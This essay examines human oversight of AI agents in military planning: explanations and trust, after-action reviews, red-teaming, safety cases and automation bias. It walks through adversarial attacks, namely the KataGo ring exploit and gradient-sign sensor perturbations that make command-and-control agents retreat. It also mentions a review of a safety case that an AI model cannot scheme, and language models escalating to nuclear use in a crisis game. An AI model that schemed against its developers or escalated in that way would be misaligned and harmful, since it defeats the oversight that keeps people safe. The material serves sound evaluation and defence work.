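Singh and colleagues tested the pictures on 70 people, who watched an agent in a Minecraft-like world fail to make coffee properly in four scenarios. In each, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw pictures of what the agent had expected at each of those moments. These extra pictures made people significantly better at identifying what had gone wrong and raised their trust.

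That rise in trust is awkward, because the agent failed or wasted effort every time and the pictures did not improve its coffee-making. Higher trust makes sense if people meant that they now knew when the agent would fail, but it would be a mistake if they meant that they would leave it to make the coffee. Explanations in the civilian triage study were likewise a poor way to catch the machine's errors, because they raised trust most among people who already agreed with it.

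A better test is whether an explanation lowers trust when it should. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an agent in a simple grid world and then compared its old and new policies. Without help, people may assume that an update is an improvement. Demonstrations that highlighted how the two policies differed made participants significantly better at judging whether the update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse. Their trust also became better calibrated. Officers in an army that regularly retrained its agents would need this kind of help, since their experience with last month's version could mislead them about the new one.

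### Reviewing its battles

Goecks and colleagues found visualisation essential for spotting unintended behaviour, but they wanted more tools because their existing ones did not explain each detail of the artificial commander's actions and plans. They had begun to feed live StarCraft II battles into virtual-reality headsets so that several people in different places could examine a plan together.

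Even with good pictures, people need to know what to look for. AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) describes research in which people who weren't AI experts searched for errors in a game-playing agent's reasoning. One such error would be to treat damaged bases as sometimes repairable, when in that game they can't be repaired. At first the reviewers explored however they liked, and their success varied widely.

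The researchers, at Oregon State University, then borrowed the after-action review, which armed forces use to work out what happened on a mission and why. For each decision, the reviewer notes what the agent did, why she thinks it did so, and what should change. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues found in two early studies that this helped people organise their thoughts and consider the agent from many angles. Some participants could also show that the agent's predictions were false, if the explanations revealed them.

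Khanna, Dodge and colleagues argue in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* that people need to locate an agent's faults, not just grade it, to decide when to rely on it. In their experiments, people who followed the AAR/AI procedure identified flaws with significantly better precision and recall than people who didn't. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that are reported. If an agent has ten flaws and a reviewer reports eight, six of them real, her precision is 75 per cent and her recall is 60 per cent. Low recall is usually worse for a commander, because a missed flaw may get soldiers killed, while a false alarm wastes time.

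Reviewing a long battle this way takes a lot of time. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues added visual tools to extend the procedure to reinforcement learning agents in complex environments. But rare failures are still easy to miss. If an agent does something disastrous in one battle out of 200, a staff that watches 100 battles chosen at random has a 61 per cent chance of never seeing it. The staff would do better to start with the battles the agent lost and the moments when its estimate of the return suddenly fell, since those are the moments it failed to predict.

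Software can check whether a strategy follows the rules. *TextCraft* (2026), a strategy-game benchmark for language models, used two AI models as reviewers. They read 270 games and wrote scripts that compared orders and attacks with the recorded state of the game. The scripts ran on all 900 tournament games. In the 270 games they read, the reviewers found no rule violations or exploits, and none of the 19,925 attack orders targeted something the player couldn't see.

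The players in that tournament could not see the game's code and remembered nothing between games, so they had little chance to find an exploit. An agent trained on 200,000 battles has had far more opportunity. Scripts like these could still detect tanks on impassable ground, but they would miss artillery that the simulator makes too accurate, because the log would match the simulator.

### Tests designed to make it fail

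A high average score only shows how an agent does against the opponents it usually meets. Researchers have trained programs that regularly beat KataGo, the superhuman Go program, even though they play quite badly by ordinary standards. In the best-known attack, the program gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Human players handle this easily once they see it coming, and a strong amateur has used the same attack to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

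By 2024 researchers had tried to defend Go programs by retraining them on the attacks and by changing the design of their networks. Retraining blocked the attacks it covered, but newly trained attackers beat the defended programs too.

Command-and-control agents have their own weak points. Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, trained agents in the StarCraft II version of TigerClaw and in a second battle, the defence of Fort Irwin. The agents saw the battle as an image of the map and a list of 287 numbers. The researchers then acted as an enemy who had broken into Blue's sensors and could alter this information slightly. If $x$ is what the agent should see, it received

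$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $L$ measures how far the agent's choice moves from the order it would otherwise have given. The formula shifts every value in the direction that increases $L$, by an amount $\varepsilon$ small enough that a person looking at the map would be unlikely to notice.

In most cases, even the smallest changes tested cut the agent's median reward steeply. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Blue's aircraft, which were crucial to winning TigerClaw, finished with 2 per cent of their health on average, while Red's finished with 77 per cent. Some Blue units moved back and forth around one spot. At Fort Irwin, Blue had learned to pursue Red aggressively, but under attack it retreated to the far edge of the map.

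The enemy in this experiment had a copy of Blue's network, which a real enemy might never get, so the results are close to a worst case. They don't show how the agents would cope with ordinary sensor noise. A partly trained agent resisted the attack better than a fully trained one because small changes to the map rarely altered its orders, but it also performed worse when it wasn't under attack. Dabholkar and colleagues left defences, such as detecting tampered data or training on it, to future work.

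People fall for deception too, but armies know a good deal about how it happens. They expect dummy tanks and false radio traffic, rest tired crews, and have officers repeat orders back. None of these precautions would stop an agent from retreating because a few thousand pixels have changed slightly.

Unfamiliar failures matter more than unfamiliar successes. If an officer wrongly rejects a brilliant plan, she loses only the difference between that plan and her own. If she delegates to an agent with an unknown weakness, she has no reason to guard against that weakness and may lose the whole force. An enemy who discovers the weakness can also choose when to exploit it. Suppose an agent loses 5 per cent of its battles, all of them because the enemy, Red, feinted twice at the same ford. Once Red works this out, it can do the same in every battle. The trick would work on every copy of the agent,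 whereas ten human captains would probably not all fall for it.

One useful test is to freeze the Blue agent's policy and train a Red agent solely to beat it. This needs no new simulator, and nobody has to imagine Red's tricks beforehand. If Red finds no way to win, that is encouraging, but the history of KataGo is a reason not to treat it as proof that none exists.

### Making a safety case

In 2026 Riedl and Matlin called for an auditable safety case before wargames played by language models inform planning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones that outsiders can check for defeaters, which are reasons a step in the argument might not hold.

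The main claim for the bridge might be that an agent with this force, out of contact for up to six hours, will lose more than half its platoons in fewer than one battle in 100. The supporting claims would be that the simulator is accurate enough, that the agent rarely loses that many platoons in it, and that a Red agent trained to cause such losses has failed. A defeater might be that Red has a new drone that isn't in the simulator.

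In some ways this suits reinforcement learning agents better than language models, because their reward function is written down and they can fight the same battle repeatedly and quickly. To support with 95 per cent confidence the claim that such losses occur in fewer than one battle in 100, the agent must fight 299 simulated battles in a row without them, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. At the OpSim agent's training speed, that would take about four minutes. Testing a limit of one battle in 10,000 would take about six hours.

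All those battles were simulated, though. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) separates evidence about the accuracy of a world model's predictions, the plans made with it, the resulting behaviour, and real operations. A battle simulator is a world model in this sense. The TigerClaw results concern behaviour inside simulators, so a safety case built on them would still need evidence that the simulators were accurate and that the plans would work with real units.

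An audit can also easily check the wrong thing. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), language models wrote 135 formal models of strategic games. Of these, 134 passed a mechanical check, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly. A simulator could similarly run without a fault while representing the battle incorrectly. Scores for following doctrine have the same weakness. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), which presents a benchmark for military plans, warns that its own doctrinal checklist and wargame check may reward plans that experts would reject.

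Outside reviewers can find such gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI model could not scheme, or work secretly against its developers. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The team found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms and unanswered objections. A battle agent's first safety case would probably have similar gaps.

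Two further problems are harder to fix by reviewing the argument. First, someone has to decide whether one battle in 100 is acceptable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) says that defence systems have accepted risk thresholds, which go back to Cold War analyses of nuclear systems, while AI has none. Second, the argument applies only to the agent as trained. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that language models in a crisis game looked for ways to de-escalate until researchers changed the game, and then used nuclear weapons. This evidence comes from only a few runs in three cases, but a reinforcement learning agent depends even more directly on its objective. If designers changed the penalty for a lost platoon and retrained the agent, they would have to repeat the tests.

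A safety case helps the officer at the bridge only if she understands it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes ways to test whether people who approve advanced AI systems have this understanding. They would have to explain the argument unaided, predict which claims fail when an expert changes one fact, and find a planted error. An examiner could tell the officer that the real river is deeper than the simulator's and ask which of the agent's plans she would still use.

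### When a plan looks right

An agent that resembles people creates the opposite danger, because an officer may accept a plan too easily when it looks like one of her own. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite good reason to doubt it.

In the Army War College wargame, the language model's first answer, a flawed plan, anchored the officers' thinking. The organisers had discouraged the team from using the model at the outset, but the officers consulted it as soon as they were allowed to. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. Some of the junior infantry officers in the Fort Benning experiment also stuck to an early opinion, which adds a little support, but they had no advice from a machine.

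In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people looked for defects in video games with or without an AI's help. The help generally made them more accurate. But when the AI misjudged a case, people who had its advice were right only 20.3 per cent of the time, compared with 32.2 per cent for people working alone. Giving the advised group background knowledge as well raised their accuracy in these cases to 27.4 per cent. The cases were hard even without advice. Officers also have more at stake than game testers, so they might check advice more carefully, or they might have less time to check it.

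Time to question a plan may matter most. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a congressional hearing on military AI at which Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, testified that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. She was discussing targeting systems, but an officer with five minutes to approve an attack on a bridge would be in much the same position.

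A planner that follows instructions can also make an officer less watchful. *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) tested a planner guided by a language model with 18 people playing the board game Risk. They judged its moves significantly better aligned with their strategy when it followed their requests than when it ignored or opposed them. A commander should want a planner that follows her strategy, unless that strategy is flawed.

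A high acceptance rate is therefore a poor goal. Suppose an agent produces 100 plans. Of these, 80 are sound, and each is worth 5 points more than the staff's own plan. The other 20 are flawed, and each is worth 10 points less. The plans look strange, so the officer reviewing them checks them closely and accepts 60 of the sound ones and 2 of the flawed ones. Designers then make the plans look more like a staff officer's without improving them, and she checks them less closely.

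| Plans | Sound plans accepted | Flawed plans accepted | Total accepted | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange-looking | 60 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 62 | 280 |
| Familiar-looking | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 90 | 240 |

The officer accepts familiar plans almost 50% more often than strange ones, but she ends up worse off because her trust is less well calibrated. She accepts sound plans more often than flawed ones by 65 percentage points when the plans are strange, but by only 25 when they are familiar.

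To measure the gap in an exercise, the organisers must include some plans they know are flawed. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend something similar for training planners, who would deliberately push AI models until the models fail. An officer who has watched an agent misjudge a river several times will know to check the crossing herself, even if the rest of the plan looks exactly like hers.
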